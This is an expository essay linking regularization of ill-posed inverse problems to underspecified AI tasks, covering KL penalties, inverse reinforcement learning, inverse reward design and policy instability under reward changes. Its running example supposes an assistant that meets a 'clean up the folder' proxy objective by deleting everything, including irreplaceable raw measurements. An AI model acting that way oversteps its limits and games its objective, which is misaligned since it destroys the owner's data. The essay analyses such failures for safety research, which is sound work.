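# Underspecified AI tasks as ill-posed problems, and what regularization can and cannot do for them

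## Ill-posed problems and how regularization makes them solvable

An ill-posed problem is a mathematical problem that has no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that changes greatly when the data change slightly. Regularization, the standard remedy, adds a penalty, a constraint, a prior belief or a stopping rule so that the problem has one stable answer. Both ideas come from the study of differential and integral equations, and today they are used in medical scanners, seismic surveys and the sharpening of blurred photographs.

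A task for an AI system is underspecified when its wording fits several courses of action that the person who set it would not consider equally good. A request to tidy a folder or cut a cloud bill can be underspecified in this way. Researchers in AI safety have proposed ways to keep a capable system from causing harm on such tasks, including stopping short of maximizing the objective, penalizing the system for changing things, and falling back on a cautious default. Each proposal adds something that the task description did not contain, just as regularization does for an ill-posed problem. The details of the mathematics determine whether this resemblance explains how the proposals work or only gives them a new name.

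### Three conditions

The definition goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who was writing in 1902 about the partial differential equations of physics. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, call a problem well-posed if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a solution, whatever the data.
2. The solution is unique.
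3. The solution changes continuously with the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the answer.

A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Attributing them all to Hadamard is slightly generous because, according to Benning and Burger (2018) in *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems*, he did not clearly formulate the stability condition, which gained equal standing only later. Stability matters most for regularization.

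Many ill-posed problems are inverse problems, in which the solver works back from observed effects to the unknown cause. A CT scanner sends X-rays through a body from many directions and records how much of each beam gets through. Predicting the readings for a known body is the forward problem, and it is comparatively easy. Recovering the body from the readings is the inverse problem. In the simplest, linear case the relation is

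y = Ax + error

Here x lists the unknown density at each point of the body, A is a matrix that turns densities into readings, y holds the actual readings, and the error is noise. The solver knows A and y, may know roughly how large the error is, and has to find x.

*Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) gives a simple example of each failure. When there are more readings than unknowns, noise can make the readings inconsistent. If a parcel is weighed twice, at 2.0 and 2.1 kilos, no single weight fits both readings. The usual remedy is least squares, which accepts the answer with the smallest sum of squared errors, in this case 2.05 kilos. When there are fewer readings than unknowns, infinitely many answers may fit. When the numbers are equal, a unique solution can exist but still be useless because the noise overwhelms it.

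### Two unknowns are enough

Suppose we want to find two unknown numbers but have only a single reading of their sum, x1 + x2 = 2. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (100, −98) all fit, and more careful arithmetic can't determine which is correct. The classical choice is the minimum-norm solution, the one closest to zero, with distance measured as the square root of x1² + x2². Here that is (1, 1), whose distance is 1.41, compared with 2 for (2, 0) and 140 for (100, −98).

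Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, proves that a linear problem with a least-squares solution has exactly one minimum-norm solution. But which solution is smallest, and whether there is only one, depends on how size is measured. If x2 counts for more, so that the squared size is x1² + 4·x2², the smallest solution moves to (1.6, 0.4). If size is the sum of absolute values, there is no single smallest solution, because every pair of non-negative numbers with sum 2 has size 2. The reading gives no reason to choose one measure over another.

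Adding a second reading that nearly repeats the first gives A the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001). The solution is now unique, but it is (1, 1) for readings of (2, 2.001) and (0, 2) for readings of (2, 2.002). An instrument accurate to one part in a thousand cannot distinguish these two cases. Subtracting the first equation from the second shows that 0.001·x2 equals the difference between the readings, so any error in that difference is multiplied by a thousand in x2.

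Strictly speaking, this second example is ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed. Bednarski and Roith note that linear maps between finite-dimensional spaces are always continuous, so a finite system of linear equations with exactly one solution always meets the stability condition. Small errors in the data can still make that solution useless in practice. True instability needs infinitely many unknowns, and Clason's example is finding the slope of a measured curve. Adding a ripple δ·sin(kt/δ), of height δ, to the curve changes its slope by as much as k. Since k can be any number, however small δ is, a ripple too faint to see can ruin the slope. The problem becomes ill-conditioned when a computer solves it on a finite grid, and Bednarski and Roith show that the possible amplification of errors grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

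Clason notes that finding a curve's slope becomes a well-posed problem if one measures the error in the curve by its height and its slope together, because a steep ripple then counts as a large error. This only helps somebody who has already measured the slope, which was the unknown. But it shows that whether a change in the data is small depends on how one measures change, a point that will matter for AI systems too.

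### Tikhonov's penalty

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov took a first step in 1943, with the idea that a problem may behave well once the solver restricts the search to plausible answers. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* (2014) dates the method that now carries his name to 1963. (Phillips had published a similar approach to integral equations the year before, and some authors name the method after both.) The solver no longer insists on Ax = y, and looks instead for the x that minimizes

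‖Ax − y‖² + α‖x‖²

The first term is the misfit, the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual readings. The second is the squared size of the answer times a positive weight α, which has to be chosen separately. The minimizer is x = (AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀy, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix.

With α = 0.01, the readings (2, 2.001) give (0.997, 0.998), and the readings (2, 2.002) give the same pair to three decimals, so the solution no longer jumps from (1, 1) to (0, 2). For the readings (2, 2.002), that move would reduce the squared misfit by only one millionth but raise the penalty by 0.01 × (4 − 2) = 0.02. The penalty barely changes the sum x1 + x2, which the readings determine closely. Bednarski and Roith express the improvement through the condition number, which bounds how much the solver can magnify relative errors. For the matrix that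 the solver has to invert here, it drops from about 16 million to about 400.

Schönlieb and Shumaylov state the general result for finite problems. If the penalty is strongly convex (it curves upward in every direction at least as much as some fixed parabola), then for any positive weight the minimizer exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data, so all three of Hadamard's conditions hold again. If the error and the weight shrink to zero together in a suitable way, the minimizer converges to the solution with the smallest penalty among those that fit the error-free data.

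The solution with the smallest penalty need not be the true one. Suppose the real cause was (0, 2) and the instrument read (2, 2.002) with no error. Ordinary algebra recovers the cause exactly, but Tikhonov's method returns something close to (1, 1). The method gives up accuracy in this case to gain stability across all cases, and statisticians call the systematic part of the resulting error bias.

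The direction of the bias depends on the choice of penalty. Bednarski and Roith write the penalty in a more general form, α‖x − μ‖², where μ is a guess fixed in advance. With μ = (0, 2), both sets of readings give (0, 2) to three decimals, instead of the (1, 1) obtained with μ = 0. Both answers are stable and match the readings to within 0.3 per cent, because the readings determine only the sum of the two components of x. The rest of the answer depends on the guess.

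With less simple penalties, it can be hard to predict which solution regularization will favor, even when we know what the penalty measures. Benning and Burger discuss total variation, a penalty from image processing that adds up all the rises and falls in a picture. It suppresses noise while keeping sharp edges. A smooth ramp and a staircase between the same two heights have the same total variation, but on noisy data the method typically produces the staircase, even when the true picture is smooth.

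### Priors and early stopping

A prior, meaning a probability distribution over answers held before the data are seen, gives the guess μ a definite meaning. Suppose the solver believes beforehand that each unknown follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around μ with variance s², and that the errors are Gaussian with variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the readings given x by the prior probability of x. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

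‖Ax − y‖²/(2σ²) + ‖x − μ‖²/(2s²)

Multiplying through by 2σ² gives Tikhonov's expression with α = σ²/s². Under these assumptions, Tikhonov's answer is the most probable x, and the weight α is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. A weight of 0.01 means assuming that typical errors are a tenth as large as the spread of plausible answers. The weight should be larger when the instrument is noisier or the prior is narrower.

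The equivalence depends on the Gaussian assumptions. Clason jokes that adopting them only to get the convenient formula is a "Bayesian crime". A penalty also doesn't have to express a probability. *Low Complexity Regularization of Linear Inverse Problems* uses penalties without treating the unknown as random. *Consistency and efficiency of Bayesian estimators in generalised linear inverse problems* (2011) acknowledges that adopting a prior means accepting an answer that combines the data with information from elsewhere.

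The Bayesian version has the advantage of yielding a whole distribution over x, and the spread of that distribution shows what we learned from the readings. In the two-reading example with α = 0.01, the readings greatly reduce the uncertainty about x1 + x2 but barely change the uncertainty about x2 − x1. Reporting only the single best answer, (0.997, 0.998), doesn't show that the estimate of the difference comes almost entirely from the prior.

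Regularization can also happen without a penalty. Many solvers start from x = 0, compute the misfit, move x a short way in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. For linear problems this is called Landweber iteration, and it is a form of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. On the two-reading example with a step size of 0.2, ten steps are enough to get the sum right, and both sets of readings then give (1, 1) to within a thousandth. For the readings (2, 2.002), getting most of the way from there to (0, 2) would take tens of millions of steps. Stopping the solver after ten steps, or after ten thousand, therefore has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty.

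Clason proves that the misfit falls at every step, but the distance from the sought solution is certain to fall only while the misfit is more than twice the noise level. Later, the solver starts to fit the noise, and the answer gets worse while the fit keeps improving. This is called semiconvergence.

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared early stopping with Tikhonov's penalty for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They matched each stopping time t with a penalty of weight 1/t and proved that the expected squared error from early stopping is never more than 1.69 times the error from the penalty. When each method has its best setting, the average error from early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times the average error from the penalty. They also showed that every intermediate point on the path of gradient descent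 is the exact solution of some penalized problem, with a penalty that is strongest in the directions the data constrain least.

Their error formula has two parts. For a direction that the data constrain with strength s, the bias shrinks over time t in proportion to exp(−2ts), while the part due to noise grows in proportion to (1 − exp(−ts))². Stopping early keeps the noise part small but leaves some bias. *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems* (2016) describes the trade-off in the same terms. Early stopping also adds outside information, though less visibly than a penalty does, through the starting point and the decision to stop. For example, if the solver had started from (0, 2), it would have stayed there.

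### The project folder

An AI assistant with access to a company's files receives the instruction "clean up the project folder". The folder holds current documents, old drafts, duplicates, temporary files, and a directory of raw measurements that nobody has opened for a year. Sorting the files into subfolders, deleting the duplicates, or archiving whatever is older than a month would each count as cleaning up. Deleting the raw measurements, which the owner cannot replace, would also count on a literal reading.

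The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. The assistant's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an old draft, it might give archiving a probability of 0.99 and deleting a probability of 0.01. A reward is a number that scores the result of an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The true objective is what the owner wants, to the extent that there is a fact about it. Nobody can write that down in full, so the system instead optimizes a proxy objective, a score that somebody has stated or that a model has learned from examples. For the folder, the proxy might reward leaving fewer loose files, in which case an assistant that deletes everything gets a perfect score.

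One defence is to compare the assistant's behaviour with some known, ordinary way of acting, such as its behaviour before anyone trained it on the proxy. This is the reference policy. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a new policy π departs from a reference policy π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action is under the new policy than under the reference. Suppose the reference archives old drafts 99% of the time and deletes them 1% of the time, while the new policy does each half the time. Deletion is now 50 times as likely, archiving is about half as likely, and the KL divergence is about 1.61 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree, and infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that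 the reference never takes. In a penalty, it plays the same role as the squared distance from μ in Tikhonov's formula. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the example lowers it to 0.64.

### What was meant, and what to do about it

A comparison between the folder and the scanner easily merges two different problems.

One approach is to infer what the owner meant from the instruction and whatever else the assistant has learned about the owner. This is an inverse problem, since an intention caused the instruction much as a body causes an X-ray reading. Several intentions could have produced the same instruction, so the answer is not unique. A prior is the natural remedy, because most people who ask for a clean-up want to keep their data. But the prior introduces the familiar bias toward the typical case, so an owner who really does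 want the raw measurements deleted will get the treatment that suits the typical owner.

The other problem is to choose what to do once the objective is fixed. Suppose the objective is to minimize the number of loose files. The assistant faces an optimization problem, with no cause to recover because no hidden policy produced the objective. Hadamard's conditions then apply to the best-scoring policy. Deleting all the files leaves none loose, and so does moving them all into a subfolder called "misc", so the two policies tie. A penalty on departures from ordinary behaviour can break the tie in favour of the subfolder.

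If the objective were exactly right, the tie would be harmless, because the owner would have no reason to prefer one of the two policies. A penalty on behaviour is useful because the objective may be wrong. A person or model may have inferred it imperfectly, and those errors then become errors in the data for the choice problem. Regularizing the choice does not easily correct them. An assistant that stays close to ordinary behaviour while minimizing the number of loose files is still minimizing the wrong thing, though less drastically.

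The remedies also require different knowledge. Choosing a prior over objectives requires some idea of what people tend to want, while a KL penalty requires only a sample of how a reasonable assistant tends to act. The penalty works the same way whatever the owner wanted.

The theory of regularization grew up around physical measurements, and its theorems do not cover instructions to an assistant. Laid beside y = Ax + error, the correspondence is an analogy:

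| | Linear inverse problem | Inferring what was meant | Choosing what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | The readings y | The instruction, its context, the owner's earlier corrections | The proxy objective, taken as fixed |
| **Unknown** | The cause x | The owner's true objective | A policy |
| **Error** | Noise in the readings | Loose wording, missing context, mistaken feedback | The gap between the proxy objective and the true one |
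| **Size measure** | Squared distance from zero or from a guess μ | How improbable an objective is under the prior | KL divergence from the reference policy, or the amount of change to the folder |

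## Why behaviour and instructions do not determine a single objective

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward that would explain a given policy, or a record of somebody following one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Economists took it up in the 1970s, hoping to work out people's utility functions from their choices. The reward isn't needed to copy the behaviour, but it matters when a system has to outperform the person it learned from or act in changed circumstances.

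Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the main difficulty, which is that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes every policy optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on the paper, points out that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still meet this requirement. Any reward that meets it still does so after being divided by a million. A solution therefore always exists, but it is far from unique, so the problem fails Hadamard's second condition. Ng and Russell added a preference of their own to the data by choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

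### One reading, three unknowns

Suppose we watch the owner of the project folder deal with old drafts. She can delete a draft at once, or send it to a review folder and archive it one step later. Deleting is worth 2 to her, sending to review is worth −1 because it takes effort, and archiving is worth 4. A reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value. Reviewing and then archiving is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, which is more than the 2 from deleting.

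Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number leaves her best choice alone. So does a less obvious change called potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for the end state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Along any course of action the added terms cancel one another, except for −Φ of the starting state, which she pays whatever she does. Let Φ be 10 for a draft in the review folder and 0 otherwise. Sending to review now earns −1 + 9 = 8, archiving earns 4 − 10 = −6, and deleting still earns 2. The total for reviewing and archiving is 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6, as before. Under the first reward she puts up with reviewing in order to archive. Under the second she loves reviewing and pays for it by archiving. She treats her drafts the same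 way in both cases.

If she always takes the best option, all we learn is an inequality. We learn more if she wavers. A common model of noisy choice makes the logarithm of the odds between two actions equal to the difference in their values, divided by a noise level. With a noise level of 1, she sends about 65% of drafts to review, and from that frequency we can work out that

r(review) + 0.9·r(archive) − r(delete) = 0.6

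This is strictly a linear inverse problem, with one measurement and three unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that, in general, a task with n states and k actions in each has nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities to observe, which leaves one number per state undetermined. A task with a thousand states and five actions in each has five thousand unknowns and four thousand measurements. Observing the behaviour for longer makes these measurements more precise but doesn't add new ones. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never occur.

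We could now take the smallest reward that fits, as Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, weighting each reward by how often the person meets the situation. They call the result the canonical least-squares reward, which in linear inverse problems is known as a minimum-norm solution. It is unique, and they prove that it is also stable, meaning that its average error stays in proportion to the error in the estimated policy, provided no action is too rare. For the owner, with all three rewards weighted equally, the smallest solution is about 0.21 for reviewing, 0.19 for archiving and −0.21 for deleting, whereas her actual rewards were −1, 4 and 2.

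Now suppose a software update breaks the review folder, so that drafts sent there can never reach the archive. Sending a draft to review now only reduces the owner's reward by 1, so she would rather delete it. The smallest reward and the shaped reward both fitted her earlier behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that had learned either one would wrongly keep sending drafts to review. Review scores 0.21 against −0.21 for deletion under the smallest reward, and 8 against 2 under the shaped reward.

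The broken folder also provides the missing information. After the update, the owner sends only about 5% of drafts to review, which gives a second equation, r(review) − r(delete) = −3. Subtracting it from the first leaves 0.9·r(archive) = 3.6, so archiving is worth 4. The other two rewards are then fixed, except that both can be raised or lowered by the same amount. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. But they assume that the person chooses according to the noise model and that we know the noise level.

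### When the ambiguity is harmless

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about a reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several sources leave open even with unlimited data. Their main results, slightly simplified, are these:

| What the learner observes | What stays open |
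|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any reward that makes the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour, with a known noise level | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keep its average |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Noise-free comparisons between any two stretches | Also the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |
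| Preferences between gambles over whole courses of action | The scale, some potential shaping, and the rewards of events that cannot be reached |

Noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. They pick the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. The error rate therefore measures the size of the difference, while choices without errors give only a ranking. This advantage depends on people's mistakes following the model.

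Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues test whether every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Nearly all the data sources they studied pass this test when the reward is used to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Noise-free comparisons fail, because a ranking of three outcomes does not show whether getting the middle one for certain is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst.

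They prove that if rewards may depend on where an action leads, a learner can fit the training data perfectly and still assign any average reward to actions whose effects change in a new environment. This matters for an assistant that meets new folders every week. Combining sources of data helps only when the sources have different ambiguities, and most of those they examined share the same ones.

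### Maximum entropy

The best-known way to deal with the ambiguity is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) call recovering a person's exact reward an ill-posed problem. They tested their method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and assumed that a route's reward is a weighted sum of those counts.

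The model has to reproduce the drivers' average counts, and many probability distributions over routes do so. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p·log p, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The solution has the form

P(route) ∝ exp(θ · f)

where f lists the route's counts and θ their weights. Among a finite number of routes, maximizing entropy is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from a driver who picks routes uniformly at random. So this is regularization in the sense of the previous section, with KL divergence as the measure of size and aimless driving as the reference.

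The answer depends on the measure. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Spreading probability evenly over routes gives each a third. An older model splits it evenly at each junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

The method determines a unique distribution over routes, and therefore a unique policy, but the weights can remain ambiguous. In the taxi data, every mile counts once under a road type and once under a speed class, so adding a dollar a mile to every road type and subtracting a dollar a mile from every speed class leaves the reward of every route unchanged. Belomestny and colleagues describe the general case, in which entropy gives each reward exactly one optimal policy but each policy still fits many rewards.

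It hardly matters which of the equivalent sets of weights is used to predict taxi routes, because they would all have scored the same in testing. On 7,403 trips held back for the test, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, against 72% for a model that picks the fastest route. But the equivalent sets could predict different routes in a city with new kinds of road.

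### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that we know how a person turns goals into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of noise. But real mistakes have patterns. Suppose the owner deletes files in a hurry on Friday afternoons and spends Monday mornings trying to restore them. She may want to keep her data but be careless when tired. A person who wanted to delete files on Fridays and restore them on Mondays would behave the same way.

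Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour does not determine a single reward. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Even if an observer knows the person's whole policy π, every possible reward R has some planner p for which p(R) = π. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because for any reward, some planner also reproduces what the person does there.

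The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object, and show that three absurd pairs come out as nearly the simplest of all:

- a planner that follows π whatever the reward, paired with a reward of zero;
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
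- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that second reward.

The proof is that any pair that fits can generate π, and a few extra lines of code turn π into each of the three pairs. So even the simplest pair that fits can be only a few lines shorter than these. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward in the correct pair also reproduces the behaviour and adds almost nothing to the length, but the reversed pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what she actually wants and reliably fails to get it.

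An assistant that maximized the inferred reward would get no guidance from the first pair. Under the second it would copy the owner, including her Friday deletions, and under the third it would do anything except what she does. If the observer can't rule out any reward, then for every policy the assistant might follow, some reward makes it lose at least half of the most any policy could lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity misleads us also requires the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is, and give supporting evidence. A sensible pair has to specify each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. People disagree about what counts as a bias, and change their minds when the questions come in a different order. Thousands of years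 of work on human rationality have produced no simple account of it.

This is the weaker half of the argument, because the sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest description of the policy π. That could be true if human behaviour comes from something like goals passing through a flawed planner, and the program spells out both. The absurd pairs contain π, so they would then be slightly longer, and a strict search for the shortest program would reach the sensible pair first. However, the sensible pair also has to mark which habits are errors, and nobody has found a simple way to infer that from the behaviour. This is some evidence that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, but it is not a proof.

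Another objection is that the argument would also undermine the use of simplicity in physics. One can describe the history of the universe by simple laws and a starting state, or by an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people think this stops physicists from relying on simplicity. But *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, notes that two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for anyone who wants predictions. The assistant needs something to maximize, and two pairs that predict the owner equally well can prescribe opposite actions.

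The reversed pair is the hardest to dismiss because a strict simplicity prior would favour the correct pair by only the few bits needed to encode two minus signs. Even that advantage may depend on the programming language, since a program that minimizes costs is about as short as one that maximizes rewards. It would be rash to rely on so small a difference to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

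Armstrong and Mindermann address this problem by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They argue that people agree fairly well about one another's goals, so people must already share such assumptions, which observation alone could not have supplied. In regularization terms, program length is a poor measure of size for this problem, and the prior has to contain information about people. That information is still needed if we ask the owner what she wants, because her answer is more behaviour produced by the same planner.

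### The stated objective as evidence

An instruction can still be informative if we think about how somebody came to give it. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which the system treats the objective it receives as an observation about the true objective. They assume that the designer had certain environments in mind and chose an objective that would work well there:

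P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true score of the resulting behaviour in those environments)

The number β expresses how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a prior over true objectives.

Suppose the owner rewards the assistant for each loose file it removes, thinking of ordinary folders full of drafts and duplicates, and the assistant then finds her raw measurements. Read literally, her objective puts no value on keeping them. But she would have stated the same objective whether or not she valued the measurements, since it works equally well either way in folders that don't contain any. The objective is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so the assistant's probabilities stay at the prior and it learns nothing about whether she wants the measurements kept. This inference depends on knowing which folders she had in mind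 and on her being reasonably good at writing objectives, which is itself a normative assumption.

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that no specification of harm can be complete, though its proof largely assumes this conclusion. Inverse reward design requires only the weaker claim that the given specification is incomplete.

If several objectives remain possible, the assistant can average over them, provided it trusts its prior, or it can keep the whole set and look for a policy that does tolerably well under each. The regret of a policy under a reward is the gap between its score and the best achievable score, and minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose keeping the measurements scores 0 under every candidate objective. Deleting them scores 1 if the owner doesn't care about them, −100 if she needs them, and 100 if they contain personal data she must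 erase.

| | Regret if she doesn't care | Regret if she needs them | Regret if she must erase them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete** | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Keep** | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| **Toss a coin** | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

With only the first two candidates, keeping the files has a worst-case regret of 1 and is clearly the best choice. Adding the third makes keeping and deleting equally bad, and the best choice is then to toss a coin. The coin toss has a worst-case average regret of 50, half of the maximum, which is as low as Armstrong and Mindermann's bound allows when any reward is possible. This is true even if the third candidate is a thousand times less likely than the second, because minimax regret does not use probabilities.

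The result therefore depends on which rewards are in the set. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include those under which the demonstrator's behaviour comes within a chosen margin of the best possible. They then train one policy while searching the set for the reward under which it falls furthest short of the best possible performance, using a second policy to estimate that shortfall. They prove that the trained policy is acceptable if the margin is suitable and the set contains a reward that ranks acceptable policies above unacceptable ones.

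The method can reduce to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a single reward if there is no margin. With an unlimited margin, the set includes every reward, and no policy can do well under all of them. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small margin and adjusting it according to how training turns out. The margin plays much the same role as the weight α in Tikhonov's method, and the demonstrations alone do not determine its value.

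## How a small change in an objective can cause a large change in behaviour

After an assistant infers an objective, correctly or not, it still has to choose a policy, and several policies may tie for the best score. Hadamard's third condition for a well-posed problem also requires that a small change in the objective cause only a small change in behaviour. This matters because any objective that a person writes down or a model learns from examples contains small errors.

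*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) splits the question into three steps. The reward determines the value of every action, the values determine which actions are best, and the policy picks from the best actions. A small change in the reward changes the values only slightly, but it can abruptly change which of the best actions the policy picks.

### From rewards to values

The value of an action, written Q, is the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards:

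Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation. E is the average over the states s′ that might come next, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose somebody changes the reward by at most δ anywhere, and let D be the largest resulting change in any value. The first term changes by at most δ and the second by at most γD, so D ≤ δ + γD, which gives

D ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

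An error of 0.01 in the reward can change a value by up to 0.1 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and by up to 1 when γ is 0.99. The change reaches these limits when the full error recurs in the same direction at every step.

A small change in values cannot displace an action with a large enough lead. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that if no value changes by more than ε, the best action can change only where its lead over the runner-up is at most 2ε, because at worst the leader loses ε and the runner-up gains ε. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 changes values by at most 0.1, so it cannot affect any choice in which the best action leads by more than 0.2. Xu similarly proves that the policy changes continuously with the reward as long as every state has a single best action under the original reward and all rewards close to it.

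### The jump at a tie

Now suppose that two actions tie in some state and the policy picks one of them. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the other the only best action. Changing a reward directly is awkward to analyse, because it also affects the value of every earlier step that leads there. Xu instead raises the value of the neglected action by ε, leaves all other values alone, and solves the Bellman equation backwards for the reward that would produce them:

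R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

For example, suppose the assistant opens a folder, for a reward of 0, and then either archives or deletes a file, for a reward of 1 either way. With γ = 0.9, opening the folder has a value of 0.9. To raise the value of deleting to 1.01 and keep opening at 0.9, the reward for deleting has to rise by 0.01, and the reward for opening has to fall by 0.009 to offset the higher value of the next step. In general, no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)ε. The policy switches completely from archiving to deleting however small we make ε, as long as it is above 0.

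Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. We can measure it by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two policies give each action. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never choose the same action. If m actions tie, each has probability 1/m, and an arbitrarily small change in the objective can move all the probability to one of them. The total variation is then (m − 1)/m, or 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.99 for a hundred.

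Xu expects ties to be common in language models, since many wordings of an answer can be equally good. Checking only the final answer creates more ties, because every line of reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward.

### Softening the maximum

Xu's remedy is a bonus for randomness. The system maximizes its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, and the best policy is then unique, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q now includes future bonuses. The formula is the same as in the model of noisy human choice, with α as the noise level. If two rewards differ by at most δ, Xu proves that the total variation between their softened policies in any state is at most

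δ/(2α(1 − γ))

Suppose a single decision with no future (γ = 0) offers action A, scored 1.01, and action B, scored 1.00. If an error swaps the two scores, a maximizer goes from always choosing A to never choosing it. With α = 0.1, the softened policy chooses A 52.5% of the time before the swap and 47.5% after it. The total variation distance between the two softened policies is 0.05, almost exactly the bound.

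| Entropy weight α | Chance of A before the swap | Chance of A after the swap | Chance of a poor action, if a hundred more actions score 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain maximizing) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 70% |
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 97% |

Any positive α makes the policy continuous, but with α = 0.001 the swap still reverses the policy almost completely. The problem can be well-posed and still badly conditioned, as with the two nearly identical readings in the first section. To be useful, α has to be large compared with the errors in the scores.

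The last column shows the drawback of entropy regularization. It pulls the policy towards choosing at random, which works badly if most of the available actions are poor. Xu acknowledges that it also makes a model's output less decisive and can leave some probability on subtly flawed or invented content. Developers more often fine-tune language models with a KL penalty, which also breaks ties but pulls the policy towards the original model rather than random choice.

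The guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 and α = 0.1, the bound is 5, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. Reducing the bound to 0.05 would take α = 10, and an action worth one point more than another would then be only about 10% more likely. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but for long tasks the theorem guarantees stability only if α is large enough to greatly weaken the preference for better actions.

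### Looking for the jump in real training

Xu tested the prediction on a model that handles text and images, built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model scoring each kind. Two versions differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model, yet Xu reports large differences between them across safety and human-values benchmarks. A third version also behaved quite differently. It used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal.

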